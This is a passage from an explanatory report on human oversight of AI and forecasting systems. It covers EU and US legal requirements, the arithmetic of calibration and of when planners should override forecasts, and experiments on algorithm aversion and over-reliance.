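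Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having somebody click "approve" after each automated result. The guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the automated result without any real influence over it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

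Courts have applied a similar test to employers and platforms. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

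The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It wanted to close a gap in protection, because otherwise the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

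The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender has to follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. This creates a problem for training, because the proportion of scores a credit officer accepts doesn't show how carefully the officer reviewed them. Suppose a score is right for 95 of 100 applicants, and an officer departs from it in five cases. The officer may have read all 100 files and found exactly the five mistakes, or may have read ten files and accepted the rest unread.

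A course that teaches officers to follow an accurate score more often could improve their decisions while making their involvement harder to prove. The retailer should keep evidence of what officers examined and why they agreed or disagreed with the score, and give them information that the score doesn't already contain. It should not make them override more scores just to appear involved.

Article 22 doesn't apply to the demand forecast, because ordering iced tea isn't a decision about a person. It could cover the warehouse tool if nobody meaningfully reviews the tasks it assigns and those tasks have a significant effect on a worker, for instance on their pay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a separate bill from the one that changed the AI literacy duty.

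### Training provisions in the United States

The EU is the only jurisdiction with a binding AI literacy duty for organisations across the whole economy, according to Interface. In the United States, the nearest equivalent for private employers is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023.

The framework calls for staff to receive risk training relevant to their duties (Govern 2.2) and for organisations to define, assess and document processes for making operators proficient (Map 3.4). Proficiency here covers how well a particular system performs and how far people can trust it. A planner, for example, might need to know that the forecast is reliable for milk but poor for new flavours of iced tea. Interface summarises Govern 2.2 fairly but overlooks Map 3.4 when it describes risk training as all the framework asks for. The framework goes further than Article 4 in one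 respect, because it includes assessment, but an American retailer can ignore it without breaking any law.

In April 2025 the White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets binding minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give the people who operate such systems enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. Agencies had a year to adopt the minimum practices, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of them.

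An American agency that uses AI to help decide on benefits should therefore already be training and assessing its staff, unless it has a waiver. A European lender has until December 2027 to meet Article 26(2). The memorandum doesn't apply to private companies, so it doesn't protect an American lender's customers.

### Can people do what oversight rules ask of them?

All these provisions assume that a suitable person can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from different countries. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement.

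Green argues that the research does not support any of these approaches. People often defer to algorithms when they should not, and when they override them, they frequently make the decision worse. Explanations of an algorithm's output don't reliably help. A rule that requires people to oversee an algorithm gives a false sense of protection if they can't do it.

Green thinks such rules can even do harm. An agency may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable, because it can point to the official who will check each result. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official. The official may have had little chance of noticing the error, while the managers who chose the algorithm and set the workload escape attention.

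Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and approve or reject it. A lender using credit scores, for example, would have to show in advance that its officers can recognise bad scores. Appointing officers and sending them on a course would not be enough.

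Other researchers accept much of this diagnosis but think oversight can work in the right conditions. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux points out that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and criticises the AI Act for giving little guidance on making oversight effective. Laux distinguishes between people whose input is required for every decision and people who step in to correct decisions. A credit officer who approves each application is the first type, and an auditor who re-examines a sample of refusals is the second, and the two need different safeguards. Laux's proposals include shared decisions and limited terms for overseers, so that the system doesn't depend on trusting one individual.

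Sterz, Baum and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The overseer needs enough power to change the system's behaviour or its effects, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A tired officer may lack enough control over their own actions. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of applications processed may have the wrong intentions, even if they fully understand the score.

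The condition about information is especially useful for deciding where oversight could work. The iced tea planner knew about the unrecorded promotion, so had good reason to depart from the forecast. A credit officer who sees only the model's data has much less to go on and may do little more than replace the model's calculation with a guess, because training can't fully make up for the missing information.

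Green's argument is strongest against rules that merely require a human somewhere in the process, and weaker against Article 26(2), which at least requires competence, authority and support. But those who propose conditions for good oversight haven't shown that ordinary workplaces can meet them, so Green's demand for evidence is reasonable even if one is more optimistic about human oversight. Article 26(2) doesn't expressly require a lender to test whether its officers catch wrong scores. Without such a test, neither the lender nor its customers can know whether the officers are protecting anyone from those errors.

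## How to read a prediction and when to depart from it

A lender needs to decide how a good officer would reason about a score before it can test whether its officers catch wrong scores. Much of this reasoning is arithmetic that staff can learn from worked examples. Most of the examples here are about a demand planner, and their figures are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Point forecasts, ranges and probabilities

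A point forecast is a single number, such as 1,000 cases of iced tea. It doesn't show the planner whether sales of 1,250 would be surprising, but a range does. If the software gives an 80% range of 850 to 1,150, sales should fall inside it about four weeks in five. The software can give a probability for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the tea will run out before Friday.

One outcome can rarely show that a range or a probability was wrong. Sales of 1,250 fall outside the range, but that should happen one week in five. The planner has to check calibration across many forecasts, which means checking how closely the stated probabilities or ranges match how often the outcomes occur.

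Suppose the planner collects 50 past forecasts, each with an 80% range. About 40 of the outcomes should lie inside their ranges, but only 31 do. If the ranges were sound, luck would produce a result this bad about once in 400 tries, so they are almost certainly too narrow. (This assumes the 50 errors are independent. If all the forecasts were for cold drinks in the same week, a single heatwave could explain most of the misses.)

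The planner should then check where the 19 misses fell. If about half were above the range and half below, the ranges need widening. For errors that follow a bell curve, each range would have to be about 1.46 times as wide, so 850 to 1,150 would become roughly 780 to 1,220. If 17 of the 19 were above the range, the main problem is that the forecasts are too low.

Ranges this poor are common in current software. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 general-purpose forecasting models on 55 datasets without training them on any of the data. The 80% ranges from one model, Sundial, contained only 40% of outcomes. On a traffic dataset, another model's 90% ranges contained 77% of outcomes. A simple correction based on the earliest forecasts raised this to 91% for the later forecasts. An employer with good records can therefore often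 correct its ranges without replacing the model.

A model that is well calibrated on average can still be badly calibrated in some conditions. One model in the study looked well calibrated on air pollution data overall, but when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below a level that should have had only 10% below it. Opposite errors at low pollution levels cancelled these out in the average, and the correction barely helped. So a planner should check calibration for busy weeks separately from quiet ones.

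*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported more positive results, finding that five such models were better calibrated than older methods and not consistently overconfident or underconfident. But it pooled forecasts for the near and more distant future, and the 2026 study found that measuring each step ahead separately gave a calibration error 40% larger on average.

Good calibration isn't enough by itself. If 30% of products run out every week, a model that gives every product a 30% chance of running out is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help staff decide which ones to reorder.

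Planners also need to know what period a range covers. In *Phorecaster 365*, a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) warn against treating daily ranges as if they described a longer period. If seven days each have an 80% range and their errors are independent, the chance that all seven outcomes fall inside is only 21%. But adding up the seven lower ends and the seven upper ends gives a weekly range about 2.6 times too wide, because high and low days partly cancel out.

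Some software can't give a range as wide as a manager wants. The models in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) output only nine levels, the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 90th percentile, so the widest range they provide is 80%. A 95% range requires an additional method.

### Why the best order differs from the forecast

Suppose average demand for a product is 500 units, with a standard deviation of 80 and a bell-shaped distribution. Each unit short costs the company 6 in lost profit, and each unit left over costs 2. The planner should order more than 500, because each unit short costs three times as much as each unit left over.

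To find the right order, consider whether to buy one more unit. If customers want it, the company saves 6. If they don't, it loses 2. With p as the chance that customers want the extra unit, buying it is worthwhile as long as 6p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means as long as p is above 0.25. The planner should therefore keep adding units until the chance of a shortage falls to 25%. In general:

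> Percentile to order at = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost) = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75

This is the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The 75th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution is 0.674 standard deviations above the average, so the order is 500 + 0.674 × 80, or about 554. Shortages and leftovers would cost an average of 255 a week with orders of 500 and 203 with orders of 554. If the two costs were swapped, as they might be for fresh sandwiches, the best order would be 446.

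A planner who adds a safety margin to a forecast of 500 and orders 554 has not overridden the forecast, so the two figures belong in separate fields. If the planner types 554 into the forecast field, the ordering system may add a second safety margin. Planners at one retailer confused forecasts with stock targets. Confusing the two also spoils any later calculation of forecast value added, the change in error that a planner's override produces.

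The rule depends on good calibration. If the true standard deviation were 117 rather than 80, the best order would be 579. The rule also leaves out much of what real planners deal with, such as delivery times, expiry dates and warehouse capacity.

The same reasoning applies to a credit officer. If the lender earns 600 on a repaid loan and loses 5,400 on a default, it should lend whenever the chance of default is below 600 / (600 + 5,400), or 10%. An officer who refuses an applicant with an 8% risk because 8% sounds high is disagreeing with the lender's figures for profit and loss rather than with the score.

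### How much weight a planner's own estimate deserves

Suppose the model predicts sales of 1,000 and the planner expects 1,400. The best compromise depends on how large each one's errors usually are, and on whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time.

Let the model's errors have a standard deviation of 100 and the planner's 200, with neither consistently too high or too low. The planner's estimate gets a weight of w, the model's gets 1 − w, and r is the correlation between their errors. The variance of the combined error is then:

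> 200²w² + 100²(1 − w)² + 2r × 100 × 200 × w(1 − w)

It is lowest when:

> w = (100² − r × 100 × 200) / (100² + 200² − 2r × 100 × 200)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and w is 10,000 / 50,000, or 0.2. The planner should settle on 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,400, which is 1,080. The combined error has a standard deviation of about 89, compared with 100 for the model alone, so the planner's estimate helps even though it is only half as accurate. Weighting the two estimates equally would raise the standard deviation to 112, which is worse than following the model.

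If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the top of the fraction becomes 10,000 − 10,000, so the planner's weight is zero. A planner who took the model's forecast and added a random number with a standard deviation of 173 would produce errors with exactly these properties, and the resulting estimate would contain no useful information beyond the model's forecast.

A planner who overlooked the correlation and kept a weight of 0.2 would raise the standard deviation to 106. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this error correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. People treat an AI's advice as independent of their own information even when both come from the same evidence, so they count that evidence twice. In their mathematical model, this double counting can make people's decisions worse than they would be without the AI, even though the AI's output is informative.

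Radiologists appear to combine AI predictions with their own information poorly. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the correlation between the two.

To work out these weights, an employer again needs the estimates that planners made before they saw the forecast. Without those estimates, it is safer to assume that the planners' information overlaps a lot with the model's, because both usually come from the same sales history.

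### Private information and the broken leg

Private information is relevant information that the planner has and the model was not given. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best-known example in 1954, as Feddersen (2024) recounts in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*. In Meehl's example, a statistical model predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction, however accurate the model usually is.

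*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that when people have information missing from the training data, there is reason to think that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can replace them.

Feddersen lists a supply shortage and a planned promotion as possible broken legs in demand forecasting, but they qualify only if the model doesn't already include them. If the model has already added 300 cases for the promotion, a planner who adds another 300 has counted it twice. A feeling that the tea is due a good week is not private information, and Feddersen's review of the research found that people readily see patterns in random fluctuations.

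Suppose a promotion that nobody entered will add 300 cases. The model and the planner have the same independent errors as before, but the model's forecast is now also 300 cases too low, while the planner's estimate allows for the promotion. The planner can also estimate the promotion's effect separately, with errors that have a standard deviation of 80. The table gives the typical error of four methods (the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily).

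| Method | Ordinary week | Week with a missing promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 100 | 316 |
| Always give the planner a weight of 0.2 | 89 | 256 |
| Use the planner's own estimate | 200 | 200 |
| Follow the model, but add the estimated effect of any missing promotion | 100 | 128 |

The fixed weight is only slightly better than the alternatives in ordinary weeks, and only because the errors are independent. When a promotion is missing from the model's data, the fixed weight keeps the planner's forecast far too close to the model's.

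People tend to give an algorithm's predictions a fixed weight. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They gave the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they knew something valuable that it lacked, which raised their errors by 20% to 61%. When the researchers steered people towards departing from the algorithm only on the basis of information it lacked, errors fell by 34%.

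*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* helps explain this improvement. People are inconsistent when they process data the algorithm already uses, so asking them for a complete forecast adds errors the algorithm would have avoided. Asking only how much their private information should change the forecast avoids most of these errors. The advantage shrinks if people also use their private information inconsistently.

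The planner still has to decide how large the change should be. If the last promotion sold 1,400 cases when ordinary weeks sold 1,100, it added 300. If ordinary weeks now sell 1,000, the new forecast should be 1,300 rather than 1,400. Averaging the increase over several promotions would be better still. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) reports an experiment in which the size and timing of the last promotion strongly influenced people's adjustments, and people consistently underestimated the effect of the next one.

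Uncertain information justifies a smaller change to the prediction. If the promotion has a 60% chance of going ahead, the expected increase is 180 cases. People usually give rumours too much weight. Feddersen describes an experiment in which participants kept acting on rumours that were right about the direction of sales only 62.5% of the time. If a true rumour means 100 extra sales and a false one means 100 fewer, the expected change is 25 extra sales.

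### Why reviewing everything can do harm

Managers often ask staff to check every output, but this can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones but mistakenly changes 3% of the correct ones. The reviewer fixes 12 errors and introduces about 29, raising the total from 20 to about 37.

Reviewing breaks even when it fixes as many outputs as it spoils. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, this happens when ec = (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives:

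> Break-even error rate = f / (c + f) = 0.03 / (0.60 + 0.03) = 4.8%

This reviewer does more harm than good if the model is wrong less than 4.8% of the time. The calculation ignores the reviewer's time and assumes that a spoiled output does as much harm as a missed error and that every error caught is properly corrected. The result can reverse if the two harms are unequal. In this example, review is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a spoiled output, which may well be true when a doctor checks scans for cancer.

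People find this hard because they concentrate on the reviewer's skill and forget how rare the errors are. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known medical example. A breast cancer test catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women tested have cancer. Among 1,000 women, the test identifies 8 with cancer and flags 99 without it, so only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Even doctors often get this wrong. Trainers should probably use counts like these instead of percentages, although von Felten and colleagues note that counts still require some mental arithmetic.

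Real reviewers can be much worse than the one in the example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos objected to 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and to 10% of the correct ratings. Acting on every objection would have had a break-even error rate of about 19%. Planted errors made up about a quarter of the judgements, so acting on every objection would have helped in the study, but it would do harm with a system that was wrong 2% of the time.

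Improving the model can also make the reviewer's job harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who checked whether face recognition software had wrongly matched two faces. Even untrained reviewers caught some of the mistakes, but the share they caught fell by more than half at the strictest setting, where the software made the fewest false matches. If the catch rate in the earlier example fell from 60% to 30%, the break-even error rate would rise from 4.8% to 9.1% while the model's error rate fell.

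Reviewing fewer outputs and choosing them better usually gives better results. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are among 100 products whose promotions are missing from the model's data. If the same reviewer checks only those 100, they fix 9 errors and spoil about 3 correct outputs, leaving about 14 errors instead of 20. Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose that software select forecasts for review by criteria such as sales volume, recent errors and the width of the forecast range, and show the planner why it selected each one.

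### What an explanation can and cannot tell staff

Many systems show how much each input, or feature, contributed to a prediction. The planner might see this next to the iced tea forecast:

| Input | Contribution in cases |
|---|---|
| Usual level of sales | 800 |
| Time of year | +120 |
| Lower price | +80 |
| Promotion | 0 |
| **Forecast** | **1,000** |

The zero gives a planner who knows about a promotion reason to suspect that nobody entered it, although the model may have the promotion and give it no effect. If the line showed +300, the planner would know not to add the promotion again.

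The table doesn't show whether 1,000 is a good forecast, since the software produces an equally tidy breakdown for a bad one. It also doesn't show what causes sales. Kazemzadeh and Naderi stress that explanations describe associations within the model. The company may have always cut the price during hot weather, in which case some of the 80 cases come from the heat. A planner therefore can't use the table to predict whether another price cut would sell another 80 cases.

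Telling staff which inputs the model has may be more useful than explaining each output. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, making the algorithm's input features visible cut prediction errors by 25%, even though its workings remained hidden. Explaining each output may increase over-reliance, according to some earlier studies that Amin and colleagues summarise.

Feddersen tested a breakdown like the one above with online participants and real Walmart sales data. Showing the components reduced harmful changes to the forecast, but letting people adjust each component separately led to the most harmful changes. People were most satisfied with the version that showed no components, so an employer that chose its software by asking planners which version they liked would have missed the one that reduced harmful changes.

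### Signs that a model is outside its range

A model is least reliable when the present differs from the data it learned from. New products, for example, have no sales history, so the software has to use sales of similar products or guess. A single year of history is also too little to establish a seasonal pattern. If tea sold well last June, the planner can't tell from that alone whether it sells well every June.

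Stock-outs are harder to notice because they look like low demand in sales records. Suppose customers want 100 cases of tea a day but the shelves are empty for three days of the week. The company records sales of 400 cases instead of 700. A model trained on this record forecasts too little demand, the company orders too little and the shelves empty again. A planner who knows about the gap can estimate demand from the four normal days, but only by assuming that the other three were similar.

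Conditions can also change after training. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that was trained on data from a dengue fever outbreak and later diagnoses dengue too often. For a planner, the change might be a new competitor or a supermarket that moves the tea to a less visible shelf. Software can flag unusual inputs to the model, but this doesn't prove that its forecasts have become worse. Inputs can also look normal while customers respond to them differently, so planners should watch recent errors as well.

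These signs mostly show that the model's errors are likely to be larger than usual. None of them shows by itself how to change the forecast. If the standard deviation of the model's errors rises from 100 to 300 for a new flavour while the planner's stays at 200, and the errors are independent, the weight on the planner's estimate should rise from 0.2 to about 0.7. But a planner who has never sold anything similar will probably do worse than usual too. It may then be better to place a small first order and reorder quickly, or to ask someone who knows the product. Kazemzadeh and Naderi's design lets planners postpone a decision or pass it to someone else, as well as accept or change the forecast.

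## Laboratory experiments on trusting AI too much or too little

A planner can know how to weigh a forecast against their own estimate and still fail to do it when busy. Company records show how often planners override a model, but rarely why. If the planners who override most also have the worst forecasts, the overrides may be the cause, or those planners may handle products that are harder to predict.

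A controlled experiment can separate these explanations because it assigns participants to treatments at random. If half the participants see a model make a mistake and then abandon it more often than the other half, seeing the mistake probably caused the difference. However, the setting is usually artificial. Participants are often members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for small sums, and they seldom use a model for long enough to learn how it tends to perform. Such experiments are therefore better at showing the direction of an effect than its size for a planner with ten years in the job.

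### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Statistical models often predict better than people, yet people often choose the human forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) investigated why. In five studies, participants saw forecasts made by a model, a human, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or the human's.

Participants who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This is called algorithm aversion, and it is a problem for demand planning, where people constantly see the model's errors.

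By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The tasks included estimating something from a picture and forecasting how popular songs would be.

Both results can be true because participants in the second set of experiments had not watched the algorithm fail and were mostly comparing it with another adviser. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

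Demand planners are more likely to trust a model too little than too much, because they forecast for a living, compare the model with their own judgement and see it miss every week. This distrust does not seem to be a fixed dislike of algorithms. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025), telling people how accurate each kind of forecast was could eliminate the effect of feedback on their choices. A planner who has seen four bad forecasts from the model may not know that their own would have been worse.

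### Does it matter if the forecast is called AI?

Employers often replace an old forecasting model with one they call AI. In the University of Arkansas study *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) examined whether this changes what forecasters do. They ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was making such a switch.

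In the laboratory, the AI label had no significant effect by itself. Participants responded mainly to how well the algorithm performed, but McKinley and colleagues found that participants reacted more strongly to poor performance if they thought the algorithm was AI. The retailer's staff also reacted more strongly to poor performance by AI. Unlike the laboratory participants, they made larger adjustments to AI forecasts in general.

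The field result is weaker evidence about the label, because the retailer changed the model as well as its name. Some staff may have been reacting to unfamiliar software or to new kinds of error. The researchers suggest that the reaction was stronger because people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails. If they are right, when an employer launches a forecasting tool with extravagant promises, staff may override it more often after its first bad month.

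Managers in the study lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. More overriding is not necessarily worse, since a large correction to a bad forecast can be right. The planner is under-relying on the algorithm if they then make the same correction to a good forecast.

### Mistakes that no single case reveals

People can lose trust in a model over its mistakes only if they notice them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied a mistake that people can detect only by comparing groups of cases. They recruited physicians online to treat imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a drug and another 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

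The labels were useless for predicting whom the drug would help, because it worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either group in the second.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated, "high" label / "low" label | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Effectiveness as physicians judged it, "high" / "low" (0 to 100) | 70 / 51 | 68 / 47 |
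| Correct judgement for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' choices helped hide the error. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the patients with the "high" label and 17 of those with the "low" label. At the recovery rates in the table, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and about 14 in the second. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To see the error, a physician would have to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in both groups.

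Planners can make the same mistake. Suppose a model predicts that promotions work for tea but not for coffee, so a planner promotes tea every month and coffee once a year. After a year, the planner can recall many successful tea promotions and at most one successful coffee promotion, whether or not the model was right.

There is limited evidence that the 223 physicians kept trusting the AI after the data contradicted it, because only those in the first experiment rated its reliability. Their ratings averaged 3.65 out of 5 and did not predict how they treated patients. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had passed any tests, and they knew nothing else about the disease, so it was reasonable to defer to the labels at first. Vinas and colleagues accept this but argue that the recoveries should have changed what the physicians believed about the drug. That seems right, especially in the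 second experiment, where the physicians gave a useless drug a middling score or better.

Every physician in the study saw labels from an AI, so the study does not show that AI labels mislead doctors more than a colleague's labels would. In an earlier experiment by the same team, members of the public made the same errors with labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI.

### Experts overrule the AI more, but not always better

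*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether experienced staff know when to overrule a model. It compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by mentioning the student's effort rather than just saying "good job". An AI suggested an answer for each case and was right in 16 of every 20.

| | Tutors | Lay participants |
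|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right answers with the AI's suggestion | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | about 79% | about 87% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 66% | about 76% |

The third row is calculated from the averages that Chen and colleagues report. Both groups would have scored 80% by copying the AI. The lay participants agreed with the AI more often than the tutors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The gap between the last two rows is 13 points for the tutors and 11 for the lay participants, so the groups were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad. The lay participants did better mainly because the AI they agreed with more often was usually right.

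The last row also exaggerates how much the AI misled people, because some of the cases were hard. Without seeing any suggestion, both groups gave the wrong answer in just over half of the cases that the AI got wrong.

The tutors' expertise is doubtful as well. They did no better than the lay participants at the task without AI, and their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the lay participants. The experiment could not assign expertise at random, so age or another factor may explain part of the difference. The result suggests that training in a subject can make people more willing to overrule an AI even if it has not improved their own judgment.

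In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. When they rejected it, professors reached the correct diagnosis in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. Professors and senior residents clearly did better than junior residents. Professors rejected twice as large a share of the advice as senior residents did, but there is no sign that they were better at choosing which advice to reject. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest difference in skill.

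### When the AI confirms a wrong first answer

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who were good at their task and wanted to win. In two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI agents they initially knew nothing about. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

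The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59%, and the teams' final answers 82%. But the teams that were best at trivia were not the best at using AI. Teams in the middle came closest to relying on the AI the right amount, while one strong team relied on it too little and one weak team relied on it too much. Nine teams are too few to prove that the two skills are unrelated, but the result is a reason to test them separately.

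Overall, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one AI repeated the team's wrong first answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time.

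Gor and colleagues attribute the first of these errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. Their study was observational, so they can't rule out that the questions a team and an AI got wrong in the same way were also harder to correct. Whichever explanation is right, a planner who expects 1,400 cases and sees a forecast of 1,390 will probably stop checking, although both figures may come from the same misleading sales history.

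Employers can easily miss this error because neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance covers cases where a planner and a single model are both wrong.

In the tournaments, experts also reacted to mistakes as they happened. Teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it answering certain questions by itself. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Most muting decisions (73%) came too late. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions in a round of twenty, so those teams lost much of the AI's help.

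The players learned from seeing results. When their two AIs disagreed, teams' success rate at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Many planners never get feedback this quick or clear.

### Human overseers and discriminatory recommendations

Lawmakers hope that people will correct an AI that treats applicants unfairly, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

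The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told those with an AI which kind they had. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done at sums or how much money that applicant had paid back in a game.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

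The AI's advice influenced the professionals too little to raise their earnings, but it did change whom they turned down. Those who worked alone favoured women somewhat, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission service, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

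The professionals in the experiment may have noticed the unfairness. The generic AI predicted applicants' results more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%), so anyone who cared mainly about their pay had a reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants indicated that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A course on spotting bias would not help much if staff can already spot it but believe their employer wants them to accept it.

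### An inventory game in which people helped

People don't always make an AI's decisions worse. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a game in which they ordered stock period by period, with real demand data. A classical algorithm estimated demand from past sales and calculated an order. In some versions, a language model reviewed that order and could change it before the player saw it. Each participant played once in each of three modes, with randomly assigned combinations of mode and product.

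| System | Score without people | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm; the person makes the final decision | 0.376 | 0.466 |
| Algorithm and language model; the person makes the final decision | 0.482 | 0.534 |
| Algorithm and language model; the person only gives guidance every four periods | 0.482 | 0.464 |

The scores measure profit on a common scale. People who made every decision scored higher than both automated systems, and the differences were statistically significant. Occasional guidance did not improve the language model's score, and the slight drop could be due to chance.

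If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, average scores could rise without anyone doing better than both the AI and their unaided self. Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same game with and without the AI, a language model, so they estimated the minimum share of people who outperformed both. Suppose the AI alone scores 0.48, 70% of people beat that score with its help, and only 30% beat it without. Then at least 40% of people must be able to beat 0.48 with the AI but not without it, so they do better with the AI than they or the AI would alone. In the actual data, this minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game.

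Players helped most when they noticed something the language model had missed, such as an order that was never going to arrive. The tutors judging praise had no such extra information, only their own opinion of the same sentence. The game was also easier than a real planning job, because it showed players how much customers had wanted even when stock ran out. The study tested language models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, that are no longer the strongest, and a better model might detect the lost orders without help.

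### When each error appears

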